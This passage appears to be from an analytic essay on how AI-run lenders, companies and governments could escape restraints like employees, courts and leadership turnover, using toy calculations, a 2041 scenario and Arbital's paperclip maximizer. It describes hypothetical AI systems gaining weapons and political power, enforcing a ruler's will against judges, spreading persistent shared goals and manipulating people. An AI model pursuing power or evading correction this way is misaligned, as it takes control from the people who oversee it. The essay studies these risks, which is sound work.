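Losing one restraint can turn a shrinking problem into a growing one, even if the others stay as strong as before. Suppose a deceptive practice grows by 10 per cent a month as lenders copy it from one another, while employees, regulators and bankruptcies each remove 4 per cent of it a month. The practice then shrinks by 2 per cent a month, and after ten years 9 per cent of it is left. Without the employees, it grows by 2 per cent a month and becomes 11 times as common in ten years. If the regulators fail as well, it becomes about 1,100 times as common.

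The figures are invented, and the number of borrowers limits how far any deceptive lending practice can spread. If every mortgage lender cheated, people would be badly hurt, but the country could survive. For losing restraints to make a difference in kind, the harm must also be able to grow until society can no longer reverse it. AI systems that acquire weapons, computers or political power might cause harm like that, since each gain would make it easier for them to get more and harder for anyone to take away what they had.

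### Restraints that depend on each other

The calculations treat each restraint as a separate obstacle, but in practice some of them work only because of others.

**Speed and legal control.** If AI managers run the lender that overcharged its borrowers by $10,000 a day, a court can still make it repay them as long as its money stays in the country. If people run the lender and its owners want to hide the money, bankers and lawyers have to arrange each transfer, and a judge may freeze the accounts before they finish. A lender that is both fast and hard to punish could send each day's takings abroad that evening, leaving nothing to repay the borrowers when they win their case. An automatic limit on transfers could prevent this.

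**Dependence on staff and legal control.** Courts rely on employees for evidence. In the earlier example of a $15 million fraud, a fine had to exceed $45 million to deter a lender with a one in three chance of punishment. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study. If the lender had no employees and that share of frauds stayed hidden, the chance of punishment would fall to about 28 per cent and the fine would have to exceed $54 million. Using the study's healthcare figure of 41 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $76 million. Losing employees' evidence would weaken deterrence, though not dramatically, and complete records of what AI managers did might more than make up for the loss.

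Courts also need people to carry out their orders, and here the loss is greater. When a judge tells a human-run lender to stop collecting a fee, its staff have good reason to obey the judge rather than their manager. AI agents would obey whoever controls them, unless their developer had trained them otherwise. Employees also depend on courts, because they are more willing to refuse an order if the law will protect them. In a state, the police and army enforce court decisions. A government with AI police and soldiers loyal only to its president could ignore every judge in the country, even when a citizen won a case against it.

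**Persistence and unity of goals.** Human organizations that last a long time get new leaders, who may want something different. Suppose each new chief executive of a lender has a one in four chance of dropping a harmful aim. The chance that the aim survives ten chief executives is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6 per cent.

Among a hundred such lenders, about six would still have the goal. In the earlier calculation, an AI-run lender that reliably passed on its goal had a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for 50 years. If a hundred lenders took their goal from the same model, all hundred would probably keep it.

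A persistent goal in only one lender would do limited harm because its rivals would want other things. A shared goal that changed every few years would not last long enough to do its full harm. If a goal is both shared and persistent, there may be nobody inside any of the lenders who wants to change course. Outsiders could still retrain the model, which would correct every lender at once. The danger therefore depends on whether a court or an owner can still get the model retrained. Anthropic's risk assessment is consistent with this. Anthropic considers hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour very unlikely, but is less sure that it could prevent a catastrophe caused by such misalignment than one caused by misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

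### Two assumptions about capability

Arbital's article on corporations ends with a list of "potential strong disanalogies" between them and a paperclip maximizer. The 2024 scenario *Looking back from 2041* (also called *A brief history of the automated corporation*) describes an economy in which most new companies are essentially AI-run. Both describe organizations without most of the six restraints, but with very different outcomes.

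In the scenario, companies automate one task after another in the 2020s and 2030s, mostly by calling on specialized AI systems for short jobs. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Over the next few years, AI takes over management at many firms, and many that are slow to adopt it go out of business because they can't compete on price. Most countries still require human directors in 2041, but the directors increasingly let AI do their work. One commenter doubted that AI would take over management all at once, since allocating tasks is very different from setting a company's strategy.

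The AI-run firms do much less harm that anyone could sue over than the human-run firms they replaced. Regulators break up the largest ones more readily than before, because splitting an automated company wastes less. After scandals in 2036, American and European laws make AI providers liable when their services help companies break the law. Small providers then sell less capable AI without limits on illegal use, and go bankrupt if a client gets caught. Estonia experiments with automated regulators, but most countries lag behind the firms they regulate. Some researchers worry that if a country's companies all use similar management software, one event could trigger the same error in all of them.

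In this scenario the danger is greater in degree but not in kind, except possibly for the shared errors. That depends on AI being useful and cheap without giving any company a decisive lead. In the scenario, technological progress in the early 2030s is only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a decade earlier, and automated research groups are slow to succeed. The scenario is presented as one possible future, not a prediction. Its account of research already looks too cautious, since about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

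Arbital assumes far more capable AI. Its paperclip maximizer can improve its own algorithms, combine its computing power into one large mind, and use tactics no human has imagined. It might design new organisms or manipulate people so well that it no longer needs anything from them. Governments and companies often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, but Arbital notes that an agent that can take its rivals apart has no need to cooperate. The paperclip maximizer also wants to kill everyone who opposes it, which few human organizations have ever wanted. Such an AI would pose a different and greater kind of danger whether or not the six restraints had ever protected anyone.

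In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect AI of this sort: progress doesn't stop at the human level. They write that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of games and learn from each result. Running a country doesn't give such clear feedback, so AI might take longer to surpass people at it.

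Some of Arbital's differences do not require AI to be smarter than people. Many AI officers, each only as able as a human one, could still think faster, work together as copies and act before anyone outside could respond. An army or government run by them at degree 4 would have the weapons it inherited and no need for soldiers who might refuse orders. The four premises matter most for organizations like these, which can already do irreversible harm. At a mortgage lender, the same changes would make the danger greater but not different in kind, unless its AI systems became capable enough to gain power outside the mortgage business.
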